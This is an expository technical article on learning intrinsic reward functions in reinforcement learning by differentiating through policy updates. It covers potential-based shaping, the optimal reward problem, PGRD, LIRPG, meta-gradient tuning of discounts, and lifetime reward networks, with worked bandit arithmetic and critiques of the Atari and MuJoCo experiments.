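# Learning reward functions by differentiating through policy training

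## Background: reward functions that are learned by training policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that follows each of its actions. An engineer usually writes the reward function, which produces this number, by hand and then leaves it unchanged. A smaller family of methods gives the reward function adjustable parameters. These methods train an agent on the reward function, score its behaviour with a separate measure, and use a gradient to change the parameters so that training produces a better score.

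Finding the gradient of the score with respect to the reward is the hard part, because the reward affects the score only through what the agent learns. Computing it requires differentiating through the agent's training or finding a way to avoid that.

### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

At each time step t the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. The policy, written πθ(a | s), is its rule for choosing: it gives the probability of action a in state s, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ a little below 1. Training looks for the θ with the highest expected return:

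J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

This is awkward to differentiate, because θ does not appear in the rewards. It only changes how often the various states and actions come up. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution the gradient of an average becomes the average of something the agent can measure while it acts, and the unknown dynamics of the environment drop out, since they do not depend on θ. The result is the policy gradient, which Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, write in this form:

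∇θ J(θ) = E[Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)], where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The agent plays an episode and then, for each step, changes θ to make the action it took more likely, in proportion to the return Gₜ that followed. For example, if a policy goes left or right with even odds and a single number θ sets the log-odds of going left, the derivative of the log-probability of "left" with respect to θ is 0.5. If the agent goes left and collects a return of 1, a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.05; a return of 2 would raise it by 0.1. The reward is a multiplying factor in the update, so the new θ is a smooth function of the reward, and everything that follows relies on this smoothness.

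### Two rewards and two loops

When the reward is adjustable, we need to distinguish between two rewards. The extrinsic reward defines the task, and the designer ultimately uses it to judge the agent. The intrinsic reward is meant to help the agent learn. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction and writes the intrinsic reward as a function with parameters η. The terms come from psychology, where extrinsic motivation means acting for a specific outcome and intrinsic motivation means acting because the activity is enjoyable in itself. In engineering, an intrinsic reward need not resemble curiosity or play, though some of the first learned ones did.

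Training then has two loops. The inner loop trains the policy parameters θ on the current reward function. The outer loop changes the reward parameters η, judging them by what the inner loop produces. Written as one problem with another nested inside it (a bilevel problem), this is:

maximise F(θ*(η)) over η, where θ*(η) is what the agent learns from the reward r(s, a; η)

F is the outer objective. In most of the early work it is extrinsic return, but it can be any measure of behaviour, including agreement with human preferences. By the chain rule, the gradient of F with respect to η has two factors. The first is the gradient of F with respect to the policy parameters, which is the ordinary policy gradient when F is extrinsic return. The second, dθ*/dη, describes how the learned policy would change if the reward changed slightly, and it is harder to compute.

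Textbooks define θ*(η) as the best possible policy for the reward η. Real agents stop short of that, so for them θ*(η) means whatever policy training produces. If an agent could find the best policy for any reward, and the outer objective were extrinsic return, no learned reward could do better than the extrinsic reward itself, and the outer loop would be unnecessary. A learned reward can therefore improve extrinsic return only because the agent learns imperfectly.

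The more familiar way of learning a reward does not nest policy training inside reward learning. People rate or compare a set of examples, and an optimiser picks the η that minimises the mismatch between the reward model's outputs and those labels. The labels stay fixed, θ does not appear in the calculation, and an agent trains on the reward only after the fitting is over. This takes far less computation, since a step on η requires no policy training. But the fitting measures only how well the reward model's outputs match the labels, not the behaviour that the reward produces, which the outer objective does measure. A reward model can therefore match its labels closely and still train an agent badly, and the fitting procedure would not correct this.

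### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Long before intrinsic rewards were learned automatically, designers added extra reward by hand to speed up training, a practice called reward shaping. The extra reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it can collect unlimited reward without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal and did not penalise it for heading away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in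 radius around the starting point.

The remedy is due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from s to s′ be the discounted difference:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This F is the shaping reward and is unrelated to the outer objective above.) Along any path the terms cancel in pairs. Each step adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts that potential on leaving, so over the whole path only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. On the bicycle's track, if the potential rises by 3 from one position to the next, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, just as it does without shaping.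 Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a shaping reward of this form is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the task.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it only gives the agent a head start. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. It shows that an agent that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but starts with the potentials already added to its Q-values. The effect of the potentials then fades with further learning. A head start may be enough for an agent that would reach the best policy given enough time, but an agent that will never reach that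 policy does not benefit from having it preserved.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped the requirement that the best policy stay the same. Animals have evolved to enjoy many things besides reproducing, and they asked which reward function evolution should favour. Their answer defines the optimal reward problem, which starts with an agent A, a distribution of environments and a fitness function F. The agent lives in a sampled environment E, learning from reward r, and its life produces a history h. The optimal reward is the r, among those the agent can represent, that maximises the expected value of F(h).

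In engineering terms, the fitness F is the outer objective, usually extrinsic return. F depends on the agent's whole history, not just its final policy, so mistakes made while learning lower a reward function's fitness. Because the extrinsic reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward's fitness is always at least as high as the extrinsic reward's.

In their first experiments, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one on every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let the agent learn for 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked when a hungry agent's reward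 was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty, while some other rewards made water so attractive that the agent neglected to eat. The agent could sense its own thirst, and with unlimited time it could have learned from the food reward alone that drinking was useful, but the thirst penalty made this unnecessary.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, examined harder cases. In one, boxes held food only during the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less for opening a box (−0.01) than for doing anything else (−0.05), so the agent practised opening boxes during the first half and already knew how when the food appeared. A shaping bonus would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food to have the same effect.

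Their other case involved an agent that could not have done well on the extrinsic reward however long it lived. A worm sat at the end of one of three corridors, and when the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, but planned as though it saw everything. Rewarded only for eating, it ate 1.09 worms on average over 10,000 steps, because it kept returning to places where it had once found food. An agent moving at random ate 60.5. The best reward found put most of its weight on actions the agent had not taken recently and a smaller weight on eating, and with it the agent ate 408.7. This reward compensated only partly for the agent's lack of memory. In a version of the same task in Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, an agent that kept track of where it had looked ate 0.115 worms per step,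 while the memoryless agent with its best reward ate 0.075.

Sorg and colleagues also let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. They varied this limit and searched for the best reward separately at each depth. With a planning depth of 8 or more, which was enough to reach food from anywhere, no reward improved on the extrinsic one. At depth 0, the agent ignored rewards and acted at random. At depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. One would expect this pattern if learned rewards compensate for an agent's weaknesses, but the evidence comes from tiny grids, and the experimenters chose the "not done recently" feature because they already suspected it would help.

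All these results came from a search that was close to brute force. To score one reward function, the program had to simulate whole lifetimes in many environments. With 200 environments and lifetimes of 10,000 steps, scoring 54,000 candidates takes 108 billion simulation steps for each setting of the agent's learning rate and exploration rate. This search chooses only seven numbers, and each additional reward parameter multiplies the amount of simulation required.

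### Following the gradient through a planner

A gradient avoids the multiplication, since one calculation says how to adjust all the parameters at once. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, also from 2010, found a setting in which the gradient was within reach. Their algorithm, policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), works on an agent that plans. The agent has a model T of how the world responds to its actions, and before each move it looks d steps ahead and scores every action a, given its observation o:

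Qᵈ(o, a) = R(o, a; η) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b)

The sum is over possible next observations o′, the maximum is over next actions b, and Q⁰ is the reward R. The agent then samples an action with probability μ(a) proportional to exp(τQᵈ(o, a)). Higher-scoring actions are more likely, and the constant τ controls how much more likely. The planner therefore turns the reward function into a policy with parameters η. The policy gradient applies to this policy directly.

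What remains is the derivative of the planner's scores, and it has almost the same form as planning:

∇η Qᵈ(o, a) = ∇η R(o, a; η) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇η Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b)

Here b is the action the planner ranks highest in o′. The derivative does not exist where two actions tie for first place, but this happens only for a negligible set of η. In the paper the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights η, so the gradient of an action's score is the planner's predicted discounted total of each feature after that action. When the agent receives extrinsic reward, PGRD raises the weights of features that were more plentiful on the route the agent chose than on the alternatives. PGRD also keeps a decaying average of past gradients, so that earlier actions receive credit for a reward as well as the last one. Sorg and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to a stable point, typically a local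 optimum, if the model is fixed and the step sizes shrink suitably.

They tested it on the worm-and-corridor grid, starting from the extrinsic reward and letting η change during a single life. At every planning depth below 6, agents that adapted their reward performed much better by the end than agents that did not. At depth 6, which was enough to find food from anywhere in this version, adapting the reward did not help. With a separate weight for every pair of observation and action, agents of all depths approached the best attainable return. A more compact reward based on recency learned faster at depths 3 to 5 but fell short of the optimum at depths below 3. In another test, the agent's map lacked the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but agents of every depth eventually reached the optimum because the adapted reward compensated for the errors in the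 map.

Sorg and colleagues proved that when the reward has one weight per observation and action, then for any policy and any model, accurate or not, some reward function makes the planner carry out that policy. At depth 0, the reward is the policy's table of action scores, and PGRD reduces to an older policy-gradient method. A learned reward of this kind may therefore describe what is worth doing in the task, or it may only encode a policy in a form tied to one planner's mistakes. Both kinds of reward can produce a high extrinsic return, so a high return is not enough to distinguish them.

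PGRD was also tractable because its planner, unlike most agents, had no policy parameters θ. The model and the current η determined the agent's behaviour at each moment, so a change in η took effect the next time the agent planned. An agent that learns its policy carries θ from one update to the next, so a change in the reward alters the current update, the behaviour that follows, the data collected through that behaviour, and every later update that uses those data. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues described learning rewards for such agents as still an open problem, and began with the shortest part of this chain, a single update.

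## Differentiating through one policy update

Two groups published this calculation within weeks of each other in 2018. Zheng and colleagues applied it to a neural network that outputs rewards. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, presented a simpler version that left the reward unchanged and applied the calculation to two numbers that control how an agent sums rewards into a return.

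### Tuning the discount factor and bootstrapping

One of the two numbers is the discount factor γ. A lower γ makes the agent give less weight to later rewards, which often speeds up early learning but can result in a poor final policy. The other number controls bootstrapping. An agent that bootstraps adds up the rewards it observed for a few steps and then uses a learned value function to estimate the rest. The estimate is less noisy than the observed rewards but may be wrong. A bootstrapping parameter of 0 means the return consists of one observed reward plus the estimate, and a parameter of 1 means it contains only observed rewards. Engineers normally choose both numbers by hand and keep them fixed.

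Let η stand for the two numbers, and let f be the change that one update makes to the agent's parameters:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

Here τ is a stretch of recorded experience. After the update the agent collects a second stretch, τ′, and an outer objective J′ scores the new parameters θ′ on it. The chain rule then gives the meta-gradient:

∂J′/∂η = ∂J′/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂η

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient. The second is easy to compute for a single update because η appears in f only through the return, which is a smooth function of both numbers.

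Strictly, θ also depends on η through earlier updates, which used earlier values of η. Xu and colleagues derived a running total of these older effects, in which a parameter μ controls how quickly they fade. In their large experiments they set μ to 0, which keeps only the effect of the latest update, a truncation window of 1.

Xu and colleagues compute the score on fresh experience because an update also fits the noise in the data that produced it, so it always looks good on that data. J′ also uses its own fixed discount factor. If it used the learned one, changing η could raise the score by changing how J′ counts rewards, without improving the agent. They chose the fixed value by training agents with four different discount factors, so their method reduces hand-tuning but doesn't eliminate it.

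Xu and colleagues tested the meta-gradient on a toy problem, a chain of ten steps whose rewards alternated between a small, reliable 0.1 and noise averaging zero. They let the discount factor differ from state to state. Meta-gradient updates produced a high discount factor at the reliable steps and a low one at the noisy steps, which cut the return short where continuing it would mostly have added noise.

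The main test covered 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play per game, using an agent called IMPALA. Xu and colleagues reported the median score across games as a percentage of human performance. When episodes began at positions sampled from human play, the median was 144.4% with IMPALA's original discount factor of 0.99 and no meta-gradient. Raising the discount factor by hand to 0.995 increased the median to 211.9%. Learning the discount factor, with 0.995 as the fixed value in J′, gave 267.9%, and learning the bootstrapping parameter as well gave 292.9%. When episodes began with a random number of idle moves instead, learning both parameters improved on the hand-tuned agent by less, from 257.1% to 287.6%, and learning only the bootstrapping parameter lowered the score to 246.5%.

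The gains also depended on giving η to the value function and the policy as an extra input. Changing η changes how the return is calculated, so a value function trained on earlier returns gives wrong estimates of current ones. When Xu and colleagues removed the extra input but still learned the discount factor, the median fell from 267.9% to 183%, which is worse than not learning the discount factor. A learned reward function raises the same difficulty, since the returns it produces also change throughout training.

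The chain rule also works when η has more than two numbers. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the two numbers with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. The network's inputs were rewards, discounts and value estimates. Before that, Zheng and colleagues had used a whole reward function as η.

### The derivation for a reward function

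Their method, LIRPG ("learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient"), keeps the extrinsic reward rᵉˣ and adds an intrinsic reward rⁱⁿ(s, a; η), the output of a neural network with weights η. The engineer chooses a constant λ that sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. The policy and reward networks both start with random weights, and each iteration has five steps.

1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy πθ and records the states, actions and extrinsic rewards.

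2. The inner loop makes one policy-gradient update on the combined reward. Gₜᵉˣ⁺ⁱⁿ is the discounted sum of rᵉˣ + λrⁱⁿ from step t onwards, and α is the policy's step size:

   θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Gₜᵉˣ⁺ⁱⁿ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

3. The program differentiates this update with respect to η. The old θ and the extrinsic rewards do not depend on the current η, so they drop out, and only the intrinsic part of the return remains:

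   ∂θ′/∂η = αλ Σₜ [Σᵢ≥ₜ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇η rⁱⁿ(sᵢ, aᵢ; η)] ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

4. The program estimates ∇θ′ Jᵉˣ, the gradient of the extrinsic return at the updated policy θ′. The intrinsic reward plays no part in this step.

5. The outer loop multiplies the results of steps 3 and 4 and moves η in that direction, with its own step size β:

   η′ = η + β ∇θ′ Jᵉˣ · ∂θ′/∂η

The next iteration begins from θ′ and η′. The agent never restarts training under the improved reward, so both sets of parameters change together over a single run.

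When multiplied out, the formula in step 5 compares two directions in the space of policy weights for each recorded action: the one that makes the action more likely and the one that increases extrinsic return. The outer loop raises the intrinsic reward for that action and, with discounting, for the actions that followed it if the two directions broadly agree, and lowers those rewards if they conflict. Because one network chooses actions in every state, making an action more likely in one state also changes the agent's behaviour in others. An action can therefore gain intrinsic reward because reinforcing it improves the policy in other states, even if the action itself earns no extrinsic reward.

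The calculation needs no second derivatives of the policy, because the reward only multiplies terms that the ordinary policy gradient already contains. LIRPG keeps the calculation simple by treating θ as a constant and differentiating through only one update, as do the Atari runs of Xu and colleagues. It therefore gives an intrinsic reward no credit for benefits that appear several updates later, and correcting this requires a longer truncation window.

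### Reusing the old episode

Step 4 calls for the gradient at θ′, and the natural way to estimate it is to play another episode with the updated policy. That would mean two episodes per iteration and twice as much interaction with the environment. LIRPG reuses the episode from step 1 instead. The old policy chose the actions in that episode, so the estimate includes a correction:

∇θ′ Jᵉˣ ≈ Gₜᵉˣ ∇θ′ πθ′(aₜ | sₜ) / πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

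The logarithm identity used earlier turns this into the usual policy gradient multiplied by the importance ratio, πθ′(aₜ | sₜ)/πθ(aₜ | sₜ). Suppose the old policy jumped 20% of the time in some state and the new one jumps 30%. Each recorded jump then counts 1.5 times, and each recorded alternative counts 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times. Within that state, the weighted record has the same mix of actions as the new policy would produce.

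The ratio does not correct for how often the agent reaches each state. If jumping takes the agent to a ledge, the agent will reach the ledge 1.5 times as often under the new policy as under the old one. But the ratio for a step taken on the ledge compares only the two policies' action probabilities there, so those steps are still counted as often as they occurred under the old policy. The recorded return has a similar error because the agent also chose its later actions under the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of every step in the episode, but over hundreds of steps such products vary enormously. LIRPG leaves this error uncorrected, and it is small as long as θ′ is close to θ.

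A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zheng and colleagues asked whether dividing by an action's probability under the old policy could make the gradient too large. It can, if the new policy often takes an action that the old one almost never took. One small update rarely changes a policy that much, so the main danger is large updates.

### A two-armed bandit

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a bandit, a task with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses between arms that give different rewards. Here arm 1 gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, which is the log-odds of choosing arm 1. The probability of choosing arm 1 is p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The policy's step size is 1. The intrinsic rewards for the two arms are η₁ and η₂, both initially 0. To keep the calculation short, the inner loop trains only on these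 intrinsic rewards.

The agent's expected intrinsic reward is pη₁ + (1 − p)η₂. Using expected gradients in place of sampled ones, the policy update is:

θ′ = θ + p(1 − p)(η₁ − η₂)

With p = 0.5, the derivative of θ′ with respect to η₁ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both intrinsic rewards are 0, so the update leaves θ unchanged. The expected extrinsic return is p, and its slope at θ′ is again 0.25. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for arm 1's intrinsic reward and −0.0625 for arm 2's. These signs are correct even though θ did not change, because the meta-gradient depends on how the update would respond to a small change in the reward.

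If the outer step size is also 1, the intrinsic rewards become 0.0625 and −0.0625. The next policy update then raises θ by 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.031, and p rises to 0.508. Adding the extrinsic reward to the inner loop, as LIRPG normally does, changes the first meta-gradient only slightly, from 0.0625 to 0.0615, because the update takes p to 0.562 before step 4 measures the slope.

At p = 0.99 each factor is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the meta-gradient is about 0.0001, more than 600 times smaller. When the policy is nearly certain, a change in reward barely changes the policy, and a change in θ barely changes its extrinsic return. The meta-gradient is the product of these two small effects. This is harmless at p = 0.99, because the agent has almost nothing left to gain. But p(1 − p) has the same value at p = 0.01, so the meta-gradient is equally small when the agent has settled on the wrong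 arm and a better reward would help it most.

Sampling makes this worse. At p = 0.01, the agent pulls arm 1 about once in a hundred pulls. Every other pull has an extrinsic return of 0, so step 4 yields exactly 0 and η does not change. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) identifies this as a general limitation of LIRPG, because when extrinsic rewards are extremely rare, the agent may never receive one, and without one the outer loop has no signal for updating η.

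Xu and colleagues objected that LIRPG uses the same samples to update the policy and to score the update, which could cause problems when the samples are noisy, because the errors in the two factors are then correlated. In the bandit at p = 0.5, if one pull supplies both factors, the estimate for arm 1 is 0.25 when the agent pulls arm 1 and 0 when it pulls arm 2. The average is 0.125, twice the correct value of 0.0625, which two independent pulls give on average. Averaging each factor over many pulls before multiplying removes most of the excess. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem without collecting extra data by splitting their experience into two parts and using each to score the update produced from the other.

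### The Atari experiments

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard policy-gradient agent that also learns a value function. The reward network received the same screen images as the policy and output a reward between −1 and 1 for every available action. A second network estimated future extrinsic return. Step 4 needs this estimate because A2C updates every few steps without waiting for an episode to end. Each agent played for 50 million steps, with 5 runs per game.

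The agents with learned rewards scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games tested, and the gap exceeded 10% on a human-normalised scale in 9 of them. Zheng and colleagues also compared LIRPG with a simple intrinsic reward, a constant bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stayed alive. Many Atari games are shooting games in which survival leads to points, so this was a stronger baseline than plain A2C. LIRPG still did better on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

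These comparisons favoured LIRPG, however, because it was tuned more thoroughly than the alternatives. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four values of a setting that weights the training of the second network, then plotted the best of the 24 combinations. They ran plain A2C only with its default settings. For the constant bonus, they tried four values on two games and used the best one on all 15. The best of many noisy results tends to look good even when nothing has improved. If all 24 combinations had truly performed the same as plain A2C, with independent errors, the best would still have scored about two standard errors above the true value on average. A fair comparison would have tuned A2C as thoroughly, or rerun the chosen combination with new random seeds.

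Zheng and colleagues chose games that A2C was known to play well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. Those games are reasonable for testing whether LIRPG speeds up learning, but they exclude games in which A2C hardly ever scores, and the bandit example suggests that LIRPG would struggle there.

They also examined what the reward networks had learned. They took the reward and policy from the end of a good run in each game, stopped all training, and recorded another 100,000 steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied considerably during play, so the networks had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent also chose actions with higher average intrinsic reward more often. The recordings do not show whether this happened because the policy was trained partly on the intrinsic reward or because the reward network had come to reflect the policy's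 existing habits.

### Delayed rewards in MuJoCo

The second set of experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent has to make a simulated body move by controlling its joints. The five bodies were Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The underlying agent used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

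MuJoCo normally gives a reward at every step. To make learning harder, Zheng and colleagues withheld the rewards and gave the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. They reasoned that an intrinsic reward, which is available at every step, could fill the gaps. The main results are for a delay of 20 steps, with 10 runs of 1 million steps in each domain. LIRPG, which learns the intrinsic reward, clearly improved on plain PPO in 4 of the 5 domains and did worse on Ant. It beat a constant bonus for staying alive in 4 domains and roughly tied with it on HalfCheetah.

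This is better evidence than the Atari scores, because LIRPG used one group of settings for all five bodies. The constant bonus was set to the best of four values for each body, so the tuning favoured the baseline, if anything. One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments extensive and solid. Another pointed out that the paper by Zheng and colleagues did not explain LIRPG's failure on one of the bodies, and a third wanted a comparison with other forms of intrinsic reward, such as those that reward an agent for encountering things it cannot yet predict. Comparisons with plain PPO and a constant bonus can show that a learned reward helps, but not that it helps more than a good hand-designed one.

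Zheng and colleagues also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone, using the extrinsic reward only to train η in the outer loop. These agents did about as well as those trained on both rewards in 3 of the 5 domains, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus alone could not have achieved this, because it gives an agent no reason to move forward. The learned reward must therefore have contained most of the information in the extrinsic one.

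The scaling of the two rewards makes this result less surprising. In the MuJoCo experiments, λ was 1 and the extrinsic reward was multiplied by 0.01, while the intrinsic reward could range from −1 to 1 at every step. The intrinsic reward may therefore have provided much of the signal even in the mixed runs, and removing the extrinsic reward may have changed little.

### Later comparisons

The 20-step delay is an artificial handicap, so results obtained with it don't show whether LIRPG helps on the tasks in their usual form. In *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020) tested LIRPG on standard MuJoCo tasks, with a reward at every step and five runs per task. LIRPG did not improve on PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. Zhang and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so this was not a disinterested replication, although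 they did use the code that Zheng and colleagues had released. They suggested that LIRPG might work best when rewards are sparse.

They also doubted that delaying rewards is a good test of sparsity. A delayed reward arrives at regular intervals whatever the agent does, whereas in a truly sparse task the agent typically receives a reward only after making major progress. The gains in the delayed tasks suggest that LIRPG can turn an accumulated reward into useful step-by-step feedback, but they do not show that it can lead an agent to a reward it has never found.

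Zhang and colleagues then worked out the complete derivative of extrinsic return with respect to η and found that LIRPG keeps only one of its terms. One of the missing terms accounts for the effects of earlier updates. The others appear only if the policy receives η as an input, which it does not in LIRPG. They built a policy that takes weights from the last layer of the reward network as input. On Hopper, they compared three ways of training η. Using only the term for the direct effect of η on the policy worked better than using LIRPG's term or a combination of three terms. Their full method, which uses only the direct term, reached higher final scores than PPO and LIRPG on all the tasks they tried, although it often learned more slowly in the first half of training.

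This is evidence against LIRPG's gradient, but weaker evidence about learned rewards in general. The direct term is an ordinary policy gradient that treats η as additional policy weights and trains them on the extrinsic reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from η acting as part of the policy rather than from a better reward for the inner loop.

Other researchers developed ExploRS to address LIRPG's weaknesses. The method, first published in 2022 and included in the thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adds a bonus for visiting states the agent has seldom seen. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. It encourages the agent to explore before any extrinsic reward has appeared, and the outer loop can learn from that reward once the agent finds it. ExploRS also evaluates the extrinsic gradient at θ instead of θ′, assuming the gradient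 changes little over one small step, so data from the current policy need no importance ratio. For agents that do not use policy gradients, which LIRPG cannot handle, ExploRS differentiates through an imaginary policy-gradient step that starts from the agent's current policy. The thesis reports that ExploRS sped up learning in several environments with sparse or noisy rewards.

*Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) applies the one-update calculation to teams of agents that each have their own policy. It updates the intrinsic reward parameters η twice per iteration. The second update uses the same chain rule as LIRPG, differentiating the team's extrinsic return with respect to η through the updated policies.

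*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on a fixed dataset, with no interaction with the environment. It learns a coefficient in the policy's training objective rather than a reward function. It updates the policy on one batch of data and scores the update on a different batch, as Xu and colleagues recommended. A second batch requires no additional interaction here, so LIRPG's reason for using the same data twice does not apply.

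*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) differentiates through N policy updates rather than one, but it uses the gradient to train a base policy and keeps the intrinsic reward functions fixed. The method takes several intrinsic reward functions as input and trains a separate copy of the base policy on each for N updates. It then computes the extrinsic gradient at the resulting policies and passes it back through all N updates to the base policy's parameters θ. This moves the base policy towards a starting point from which N updates on an intrinsic reward lead to high extrinsic return.

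## Learning one reward function over many agents' lifetimes

LIRPG trains its reward function alongside one agent on one task, and it judges the reward function only by the result of the next policy update. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues removed both restrictions by returning to the original optimal reward problem, in which many agents each live a whole lifetime under the same reward function.

A lifetime is all of one agent's experience from the start of its training to the end, and it usually spans many episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a task from a distribution and gives the agent a policy with random weights. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone. When the lifetime ends, the program discards the policy and passes only the reward parameters η to the next agent. The reward function therefore has to encode information that helps an untrained agent on any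 task in the distribution, such as where rewards tend to be or what an agent must do before it can reach them.

The outer objective is the expected lifetime return:

J(η) = E[Gˡⁱᶠᵉ], where Gˡⁱᶠᵉ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … until the end of the lifetime

The rewards in this sum are extrinsic, and the average is over tasks, starting policies and chance events. Because the sum runs across episodes, an agent can make up for a poor episode if what it learns there raises its return in later ones. As in the original problem, early mistakes also lower the sum, which favours rewards that lead to faster learning.

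### A reward function with a memory

The policy network in this method receives the current state and has no memory of earlier episodes. Suppose an agent collects an extrinsic reward of 0.9 for reaching an object in its first episode. Its observations in the second episode contain no information about that reward, so only a change in its weights can make it act differently.

Zheng and colleagues put the memory in the reward function instead. They used a recurrent neural network that reads every state, action and extrinsic reward in the agent's lifetime in order, along with a marker for the end of each episode. Its internal state carries over between episodes, so the intrinsic reward for reaching a given place can change over the lifetime. Reaching an unfamiliar corner might earn a positive reward the first time and nothing the tenth time, as with a hand-designed exploration bonus. Unlike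 a bonus based only on the number of visits, the network can also take account of what the agent found in the corner.

For each lifetime, the program draws a task and a random policy, then repeats these steps until the lifetime ends:

1. The agent acts for a few steps with its current policy, between 4 and 16 depending on the domain.

2. The inner loop makes one policy-gradient update on the intrinsic rewards from those steps.

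3. After N rounds of acting and updating, the outer loop differentiates the lifetime return through the N updates and changes η.

4. The program also updates a second network, the lifetime value function, which estimates how much extrinsic reward the rest of the lifetime will bring.

5. The agent carries on from its latest policy under the changed reward.

Zheng and colleagues set the truncation window, N, to 5 in every domain. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own task and starting policy, and averaged the meta-gradients across lifetimes to reduce noise.

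### The gradient through several updates

To derive the meta-gradient, Zheng and colleagues treated the whole learning agent as a single policy. Given the starting weights and the history so far, the updates determine the current weights θₜ, and these determine the probability of each action. The parameters of this larger policy are η, because the reward function determines how the history changes the weights. The ordinary policy gradient therefore applies to it, and the chain rule gives:

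∇η J(η) = E[Gₜˡⁱᶠᵉ ∇θₜ log πθₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ∇η θₜ]

Gₜˡⁱᶠᵉ is the extrinsic return from step t to the end of the lifetime. The middle factor is the change in weights that would make the agent's action more likely. The last factor, ∇η θₜ, describes how the weights at step t would differ if η had been slightly different during earlier updates. In practice, the program subtracts the expected return from Gₜˡⁱᶠᵉ. If the return after an action is higher than expected, the outer loop moves η in the direction that would have made that action more likely.

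The program builds up ∇η θₜ one update at a time. Let g(θ, η) be the policy gradient on the intrinsic reward and α the step size:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α g(θₖ, η)

∇η θₖ₊₁ = ∇η θₖ + α [∂g/∂η + (∂g/∂θₖ) ∇η θₖ]

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier updates. Inside the brackets, ∂g/∂η is the direct effect of the reward on the latest update, and is the only term LIRPG keeps. The remaining term arises because earlier updates changed θₖ, and an agent with different weights would make a different update from the same data. Computing it requires second derivatives of the policy.

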